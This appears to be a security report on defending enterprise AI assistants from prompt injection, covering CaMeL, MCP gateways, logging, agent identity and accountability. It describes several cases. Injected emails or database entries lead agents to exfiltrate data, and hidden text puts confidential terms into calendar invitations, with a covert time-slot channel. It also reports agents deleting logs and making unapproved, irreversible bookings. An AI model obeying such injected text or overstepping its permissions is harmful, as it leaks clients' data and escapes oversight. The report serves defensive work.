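CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the assistant's next action. It works in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that sets out every tool call.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
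3. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
5. Before each call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

For `/prospect-research`, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("Harrow Freight")
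mails = search_mail("Harrow Freight")
draft = reader("Write an introduction", notes, mails)
send_email(to=address_from_user, text=draft)
```

A hostile email among the search results can distort the draft, but it can't add a fifth line to the program. The labels deal with what the draft contains. Anyone who receives it must have the right to read everything that went into it:

```
readers(draft) = readers(notes) ∩ readers(mails)
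```

If only the sales staff may read the notes, the policy blocks the email to Harrow Freight, even if the draft contains nothing confidential. The account manager would have to approve an exception. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and says reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work with injected attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. CaMeL does worst on tasks where the next step depends on the content of a text. If the account manager asks the assistant to send the documents Harrow Freight requested by email, the planner can't list them, because it never reads the email. The planner can write branches for likely requests, and the email can then influence which branch runs, but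 the email can't add a new branch.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate. They gave three agents CaMeL and asked the main one to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data elsewhere. The main agent's planner never received this instruction, but the program included it in the summary it sent to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

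A proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data from tools. The receiving planner reads the instruction but can't see the data, which travels separately in variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers tested five models on fixed attacks adapted from AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each combination of model and set-up. They measured the loss in completed tasks on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional work.

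| | Attacks that succeeded, five models | Loss in completed tasks, five models | Loss, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded. A company with a recent model would therefore lose about one task in seven for a small measured reduction in successful attacks. The main reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has written yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero does not mean it is immune, since stronger attackers have had some success against every leading model in a large adaptive test.

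That guarantee covers the sequence of actions. The researchers tested the system without data policies, so the results don't show how well the reader labels work or how many more tasks they would block. A company would also have to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner writes its program before it receives any.

Other successors address different gaps. CaMeLoT adds checks on a plan before it runs. *SPA* (2026) preserves the labels on data that an assistant keeps between requests, so text from a stranger's email still counts as untrusted when the assistant uses it a week later.

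### Controls in enterprise products

Vendors now sell many of the simpler limits. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe several for its Enterprise plan, and Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) lists their status as of early November.

| Control | Status | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector permissions by role | Added in May 2026 | Sets which connectors and individual tools each group of staff can use | Doesn't examine what a permitted call contains |
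| Skill and plugin scanning | Beta since August 2026 | Checks third-party files when someone uploads or edits them | Can miss attacks in plain language, like other scanners |
| Inference hooks | General release in November 2026 | Asks a server chosen by the company to allow or deny requests | Doesn't send that server tool descriptions or images |
| Security center | Beta since November 2026 | Compares settings with Anthropic's recommendations | Changes nothing, and can't read some centrally managed settings |
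| Security sensor in Cowork | Beta in November 2026 | Runs the company's monitoring software in Cowork's virtual machine | Covers that machine, not remote servers |

Inference hooks are the control most relevant to misled models. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* explains that Anthropic sends the conversation to the customer's server when a prompt arrives, before tool calls run and when their results return. Despite the name, the hooks don't run code from a plugin. Because the server receives the conversation, it can compare a tool call with what the user asked for, which a gateway that receives only the call can't do.

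The details determine how much protection a company gets:

- The check before tool calls works only if an administrator has switched on "Validate tool calls".
- The server never receives tool definitions, so it can't detect a poisoned description directly.
- It can allow or deny a request, but can't remove one confidential line from it.
- Nobody checks the model's final response to the user.
- If the server fails or takes too long, by default more than five seconds, a setting determines whether Anthropic blocks the request or lets it through. After repeated failures, that setting applies to every request until the server recovers.

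The company also has to decide which actions are acceptable. Palo Alto Networks offers a server that applies a company's existing data loss prevention (DLP) rules to Claude. Those rules detect confidential material, but may not detect when a search for another customer's deals serves an outsider's purpose.

The self-hosted version of Managed Agents, which Anthropic announced in November, addresses the theft of stored credentials. A company keeps its agents, credentials and session history in its own environment, but then has to guard them itself.

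No outside test appears to have measured how many attacks any of these controls stop. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) reviews the feature's documentation, not its performance. Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic has fixed a fault that made its desktop app ignore a company's default policy for tools. Administrators who block a tool should therefore check that the block works by trying to use the tool, and check again after updates.

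### The limits applied to the sales plugin

The sales plugin has twelve dangerous paths, each leading from text written by an outsider, through private data, to an email or a web request. Each limit below is applied on its own, without the others.

| Limit | Paths it closes | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of plugins and servers | None, because the company has approved every part | Trying a new connector before anyone has reviewed it |
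| Sandbox for local programs | None, because the paths run through remote services | Scripts that need other folders or open network access |
| Signed tool definitions | None, because the text comes from emails, forms and web pages | Using an updated tool before someone approves it |
| No tool for sending email | The 6 that end in an email | Sending without the account manager, who must send each draft herself |
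| Web access to approved sites only | Up to 8: the 6 that end in a web request and 2 that start on a web page | Reading a prospect's own website until someone adds it |
| Email only to confirmed customers | The 6 that end in an email, unless the attacker is a customer | The first email to a new prospect |
| CaMeL in both agents, with protected messages between them | All 12, if the attack needs to add a step | Tasks in which an email determines what to do next |

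The first three limits close none of the twelve paths, which exist even if every part of the plugin is sound. A company still needs these limits because they protect against hostile plugins, flawed programs and changed descriptions.

Blocking the sending tool and restricting web access to approved sites would together close all twelve paths, provided that no attacker can collect data through an approved site. The assistant could still read the customer database, look up news on approved sites and write drafts. This seems the best choice for `/prospect-research`, because the account manager loses only automatic sending and access to other sites.

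The rule about confirmed customers is hard to apply because an attacker could use the company's enquiry form to add their own address to the customer database. The gateway would need a list of addresses that staff have checked. Even then, the rule would conflict with `/prospect-research`, which is meant for writing to people who are not yet customers.

### Whether a standard protocol lowers the risk

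MCP may also reduce risk. A company with twenty separate integrations has twenty ways of signing in, recording calls and naming operations, and its security team has to learn them all. With MCP, every call has the same format, so one gateway can apply a rule to all twenty systems, and an administrator can switch off a connector in one place. Errico and colleagues, who work for security and MCP companies, recommend a gateway as the single point of enforcement for this reason.

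The results of Maloyan and Namiot don't refute this argument, because they compared MCP with direct function calls and used no gateway in either case. The argument does depend on several conditions:

- Every call passes through the gateway. Calls to local STDIO servers don't cross the network, and hooks, scripts and a host's built-in web search may not use MCP at all.
- The rules reflect what each tool does. MCP standardises the format of a call but not its meaning, so "share", "post" and "invite" may all send data to outsiders.
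- Somebody replaces the review that, as Errico and colleagues note, engineers used to carry out before connecting a system.
- The gateway is secure and handles its own failures safely, because an intruder who controls it may reach every connected system.
- The number of connections doesn't grow faster than the risk of each one falls.

If a company moves from five integrations to twenty connectors, the average risk per connection has to fall by three-quarters to keep the total the same, without counting the risks from combining them.

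Gateways also differ. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven, including one from Amazon Web Services, and looks at how they handle two tools with the same name. If a new server offers its own `send_email`, the gateway's rule may determine which server receives the message. Some gateways also show the model a search function instead of the full list of tools. This puts fewer tool descriptions in the context, but the outcome depends more on how the search ranks the tools.

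The argument is therefore convincing for a company that blocks routes around the gateway and reviews each new server. If employees can add connectors that bypass the gateway, the standard mainly makes it easier to create uncontrolled connections.

### Data that leaves in a calendar invitation

Suppose the sales company blocks the email-sending tool and restricts web access, then adds a calendar connector. Someone posing as a manager at Harrow Freight emails the account manager to request a meeting, and the account manager asks the assistant to arrange it. Hidden text in the email leads the model to put another customer's contract terms in the invitation's notes, and the calendar service sends the invitation to the impostor.

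The company has approved the connector, whose tool definition is unchanged, and the account manager has permission to create events. The network filter permits the request because it goes to the calendar provider. Blocking the email tool doesn't stop the message, because the calendar service sends it.

Administrators can avoid this by leaving the calendar read-only. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector has been able to manage calendar events since July 2026, but only if administrators consent to the permissions and enable its write tools. But for a sales team, inviting customers is much of the reason to connect a calendar.

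A server behind inference hooks could check the guest and the notes before the call runs. An invitation may properly include contract terms that belong to the guest's own company, so a rule against prices would block legitimate meetings. The server would need to know which customer the terms belong to. CaMeL's reader labels could provide that information if someone had labelled the records correctly and the impostor's address didn't count as Harrow Freight's.

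Changing an existing event is harder to check:

```
create_event(guests=["manager@harrow-freight.example"], notes="...")
update_event(id="evt_381", notes="...")
```

The second call contains no address, but the calendar may send the new notes to everyone already on the guest list. A rule that checks the call only for outside recipients would let it through, so the gateway has to look up the event first.

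A better rule is to let the assistant set the time and place but remove free text, including the title, from any event with outside guests. The account manager can add an agenda herself. An attacker could then encode data only in details such as the choice of time. If the model can choose among 16 time slots, each invitation can carry four bits, so a random ten-letter code would take twelve invitations, which the account manager would probably notice.

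## Knowing what extensions did and who answers for it

Technical limits won't stop every harmful action. After one gets through, the company has to find out which extension caused it, what happened and who should put things right. It needs four things for this:

- An inventory is a current list of the extensions in use, with their versions, access and owners.
- Logging means recording what those extensions do.
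- Attribution means connecting a recorded action to whoever caused it, such as the user, an agent or the author of an injected text.
- Accountability means that a particular person or organisation has to explain the action, repair the damage and accept the consequences.

A company can have each of these without the next. It can list its mailbox connector without recording any calls to it. It can record every email sent from the account manager's address without knowing whether she or the assistant sent each one. It can establish that a hostile web page caused the assistant to send an email, yet have nobody responsible for warning the affected customers. The company may have to answer to those customers even if it never finds the cause.

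### Finding every extension

The NSA advises organisations to list all their MCP agents and tools, with each one's version, patch history and known security problems. When someone discloses a flaw in a server, a company with such a list can quickly check whether it has the affected version.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, goes further and recommends a registry of trusted agents. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and systems should refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. An unlisted agent then stops working, which gives its owner a reason to register it.

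Employees who install a server without approval are unlikely to report it. The NSA therefore recommends regular network scans for servers that lack a sign-in, have known flaws, run without approval or have unregulated internet connections. Servers may change the port they use, so it helps to compare each scan with the previous one. But a network scan finds only some extensions, and a company needs several sources:

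| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Servers that accept network connections | Local servers that use STDIO, skills and hooks |
| Identity provider | Connectors that staff sign in to with a work account | Servers without a sign-in or with their own keys |
| Files on staff computers | Local servers, skills and hooks | Remote servers that staff added through a website |
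| The assistant's admin settings | Plugins and connectors in that assistant | Those in other assistants |

Comparing two sources also gives a rough idea of how many servers both have missed. Suppose the inventory lists 40 network servers and a scan finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The inventory contains 24 of the scan's 30 servers, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all network servers, then:

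```
estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50
```

The two lists contain 46 different servers, so about four are on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because a well-known server is more likely to appear on both lists than one that a single employee set up.

Surveys of security managers are weaker evidence, since a manager can't count connectors that nobody reported. A company that sells discovery software also benefits from an alarming result, so readers should check a survey's sponsor, sample and exact question before using its percentages.

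### One harmful email and its records

In the earlier example, the research sub-agent recommended giving Harrow Freight other customers' rates, because a web page included a request for new suppliers to provide them. Suppose the company now lets the assistant send email without review, so the main agent looks up three customers' rates and sends them. Two weeks later, one of the three customers complains.

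With reasonably good logging, an investigator would find these records:

| Record | What it would normally hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| User's command, in the host | Her name, the time and the command | Any mention of other customers |
| Main agent, in the host | The conversation, the sub-agent's task and report, and each tool call | A reliable account of why the model chose each call |
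| Sub-agent | Its searches, the addresses of the pages it opened and its report | Often the text of the pages as it was that day |
| Customer-database connector | Four look-ups with her token | The request behind them |
| Mailbox connector | The call to send the email | Where the rates came from |
| Mail service | The sender, recipient, time and a message number | Any sign that an assistant sent it |

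The chain can break in three places. If the host has deleted the sub-agent's transcript or the page has changed, the investigator can't confirm what led to the recommendation. The host and the connectors keep separate records, so the investigator has to match them by user and time, which is unreliable if the account manager ran several tasks at once. The mail service gives the message its own number, which may not appear in the other records.

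Some of the records may not exist. According to the NSA, the protocol leaves audit logging to whoever builds each server, and many servers keep no logs or record only basic operational data. If another company runs the server, the sales company also needs a contractual right to see the server's logs.

### What a shared trace identifier repairs

A trace identifier is a number that every component attaches to its records of the same task. Model Context Protocol reports that some tools already passed one along, and that the 2026-07-28 revision fixed the names of the fields. The main field goes in the request's `_meta` block:

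```
"traceparent": "00-7c1e0b5a9d3f4e2288b6d41f05a9c3e7-5d2f81a06be94c13-01"
```

The long number identifies the whole task, and the shorter one identifies the step that made this call. If every component records both, monitoring software can put the steps in a tree:

```
/prospect-research Harrow Freight
└─ main agent
   ├─ web-research sub-agent
   │  └─ open page: supplier requirements
   ├─ customer database: four look-ups
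   └─ mailbox server: send email
      └─ mail service: accept message
```

The investigator no longer has to match records by time and can trace the email back to the page in one search. The tree shows that the main agent received the sub-agent's report before it looked up the rates, but this order doesn't prove that the report caused the look-ups, so the investigator still has to read the report.

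The identifier can only connect records that exist. The protocol doesn't require requests to include trace fields, and a mail service that doesn't use MCP may ignore them. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save space. If the company keeps one in a hundred, it will probably have no trace of this email. It should keep every trace in which the assistant sends or changes something.

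The same revision deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from different programs. A company that relies on the old feature has at least a year to replace it.

Complete records can themselves expose confidential data. The NSA recommends logging the exact inputs to each call, the identities behind it and, where feasible, a hash of the result (a short code computed from it). For the email to Harrow Freight, the inputs include the three customers' rates, so anyone who can read the log can read those rates.

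The company can use a hash of the supplier page to check whether a saved copy matches what the sub-agent read, but nobody can reconstruct the page from its hash. If Harrow Freight has edited the page and no copy exists, the company can use the hash to prove only that the page has changed.

An assistant also shouldn't be able to alter its own records. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

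### Why the employee's name is not enough

The mail service records the account manager as the sender. The record would be the same if she had typed the email herself, if the assistant had sent it at her request, if the assistant had followed instructions in a stranger's text, or if a thief had used her token. An investigator who saw only that record would start with her.

*Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, says that running agents under users' accounts undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that someone did something so that they can't credibly deny it. An account manager who leaked the rates could blame the assistant, and an innocent one would struggle to prove they hadn't leaked them.

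It also delays detection. Monitoring software often looks for unusual user behaviour, and an assistant that reads customer records and sends email behaves much like an account manager. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker changes contracts and approves payments through a purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

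NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A standard called OAuth Token Exchange can record both parties in one token:

```
{"sub": "account.manager@sales.example",
 "act": {"sub": "sales-assistant"}}
```

The `sub` field at the top identifies the person whose authority the token represents, and `act` identifies the agent using it. The company could then search for everything the assistant did for her, or cut off the assistant without locking her out of her mailbox. It could also set stricter rules for the assistant than for her, such as requiring approval for any email to a new address.

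The record would still show the assistant acting on her behalf when it sent the rates, although she never asked for that. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should distinguish human intent from agent execution, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The token identifies who carried out the action, but to establish intent, the company also has to keep her original command and link it to the call.

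An approval click is weak evidence of intent. NIST warns that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they are meant to provide.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked three design questions that remain open: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. The company could use both kinds of identity. A permanent name for the assistant would make it easier to find everything it has done, and a new identifier for each task would isolate a single run.

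### A test of delegated authority

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how well existing software and standards control and record delegation. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they require the system around the model to keep the agent within the authority it received.

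The researchers derived eight requirements from four kinds of attack. They then compared the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three software kits for building agents, with the authorization rules in the 2026-07-28 version of MCP. They ran the attacks on LangGraph with a script in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. They also assessed nine identity and delegation standards.

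| Requirement | The three kits | MCP | Standards that can fully meet it, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's grant is traceable through every delegation | No | Partly | 3 |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No | No | 2 |
| A stolen token is useless to anyone else | No | Partly | 3 |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes | 5 |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly | 1 |
| Revocation takes effect promptly everywhere | No | Partly | 0 |
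| A complete log shows any tampering | No | No | 0 |
| Software outside the model decides what to permit | No | Partly | 3 |

Testing or inspection showed that all four attacks succeeded against the kits' defaults. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three attacks. The kits aren't presented as authorization systems, so developers have to add the protection themselves.

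No standard fully covers audit or revocation, the two requirements that matter most after an incident. So a company that buys only products based on recognised standards could still be unable to reconstruct the email to Harrow Freight or quickly stop the agent that sent it.

The results in the MCP column are somewhat uncertain. The paper's separate table of standards gives MCP partial credit for audit and none for changing keys or revocation, the reverse of the results above. The "yes" for quick expiry is also generous, since the MCP specification recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them.

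Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token for each delegation and checks every call. It stopped all four attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The researchers then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with the user's full token could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. This follows from the design, because the broker permits only the actions listed for each task. The simulation doesn't show how well anyone could write such lists for real work, and the researchers haven't tested the broker with a live model or released its code.

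For `/prospect-research`, the outcome would have depended on what the list contained. If it had contained only Harrow Freight's record, the broker would have blocked the three look-ups of other customers' rates. With all northern accounts on the list, the assistant would have sent the same email, but the company would have had a better record of it.

### Which official documents are binding

The joint guidance, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the links between components, and accountability. Its strictest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. An assistant that reads contracts and sends emails to customers would probably not qualify, although one that only summarises public news might.

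The guidance also divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. The sales company is an operator, and its tasks include monitoring agents continuously, deciding which actions need a person's approval and assigning responsibility for errors. The agent should never decide when it needs approval.

The NSA's own information sheet of May 2026 deals only with MCP. Besides inventories, scans and logs, it recommends:

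- choosing servers that someone still maintains
- grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle
- checking inputs, and treating every output as untrusted before passing it on
- confining tools in sandboxes and filtering outgoing traffic
- signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them
- sending records to the organisation's existing security monitoring

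Part of the sheet covers sessions, which MCP removed in July. Its criticism that MCP doesn't require activity to be tied to an identity still holds, because authorization remains optional.

Later American documents mostly describe work in progress. Because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, they use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't limit them to unusually powerful systems. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The project's page at the NCCoE, a NIST centre, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and still invites comments.

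| Document | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, April 2026 | Those who design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Advice |
| NSA information sheet, May 2026 | Organisations that adopt MCP | Advice |
| NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* | Organisations that use or develop AI | Guidelines, with those for agents still planned |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) | Mainly those who train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |
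| Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* | Australian government agencies | Government standard for agencies |

None of these documents is legally binding on a private sales company. The Australian addendum sets out what agencies "must" do, and it calls for ways to halt agents quickly and restore the last safe state. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum also recommends "control towers" for central oversight. A company's duties under its contracts and data-protection law still apply, whether a person or an assistant sends the email. A customer could also make the advice binding by writing it into a contract.

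The key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. But their definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The leaked rates fall outside this definition if Harrow Freight's page was written to trick the assistant, but may fall within it if the page was legitimate and the assistant went too far on its own. The company may therefore have to finish much of its investigation before it knows which kind of incident it had.

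### Who answers for the email

The company can make a case against each of four parties, but each also has a defence:

| Party | Why it should answer | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | It designed the model, the prompts and the default settings | It didn't know about the confidentiality promise or choose the connectors |
| The server's publisher | It controls the server's code and what happens to the data | The server correctly carried out a valid call |
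| The employer | It connected the systems, set the permissions and allowed sending without review | It can't inspect the model or prevent every change by a supplier |
| The employee | She started the task | She didn't choose the settings and never saw the email |

Makers often argue that the user consented. Anthropic, for example, argued that a user who trusts a project also accepts its settings. This argument is reasonable if the user could see and understand what they were accepting. It is much weaker for the account manager, who typed a command for research and had no chance to read the result.

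The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but it doesn't settle how to divide the cost of an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work in November 2026, after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made changes in a gym's booking system without its user's explicit approval. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo.

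Who must help the injured party is a separate question from who pays in the end. The user, the assistant's maker and the operator of the booking system could argue for months about who was at fault for the customer losing their place. But the customer had no dealings with the assistant or its user, and the gym was best able to give the place back.

The employer should answer to the three customers for the email to Harrow Freight. It promised them confidentiality, gave the assistant access to their rates and decided that nobody had to review the email. It can then try to recover costs from a supplier that contributed to the leak, such as the maker of a host that ignored a setting meant to block sending. The server's publisher would share the blame if the server had secretly copied the email, as `postmark-mcp` did, but here the server only delivered it.

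The account manager should answer for what she could control. If she had seen the full email and approved it, she would bear some responsibility, but less if the company had asked her to approve hundreds of emails a day. Every connector in the inventory should have a named owner, so that the sales, IT and security departments don't each assume that another is dealing with the leak.

### Complete logs that nobody could read in time

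Suppose the company has fixed all its records, so that every call has a trace identifier, the assistant has its own identity and no one can alter the log. On Friday evening, a sales manager asks the assistant to write to 300 prospects. It makes 1,200 tool calls in an hour, and 40 of the emails contain another customer's rates. On Monday, the security team can use the records to explain exactly how each error happened, but the records did not prevent any of them.

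Nobody could have read the log fast enough to stop the emails. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to judge a short description of a request. At that speed, one person would review about 220 of the 1,200 calls in the hour and need almost five and a half hours for all of them.

The company should answer for the 40 emails just as it would with poor logs, even if no reasonable person could have acted sooner. It decided how fast the assistant could send email, and the joint guidance had already warned that agents can outpace human monitoring. Complete records help the company explain the leak and make it much easier to contact the right customers, but they don't show that it had the assistant under control.

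The damage depends on how fast the assistant works and how long it takes someone or something to stop it:

```
emails sent before the stop = emails per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)
```

The assistant sends five emails a minute. If an automatic check notices the problem after ten minutes and stops the assistant two minutes later, 60 emails will have gone out. If the mail system holds every email from the assistant for 15 minutes, none will have gone out by then.

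In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to interrupt an agent. The joint guidance adds limits on how fast agents work and rules that automatically reduce their permissions after unexpected behaviour. Automatic checks can still miss a customer's rates in an email, so the company should also limit how many emails the assistant can send before a person reads a sample.

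The company doesn't need to delay changes to deals in the customer database if it can restore the old values. An account manager who has read a reply could also release it at once, so the rule wouldn't keep the customer waiting.
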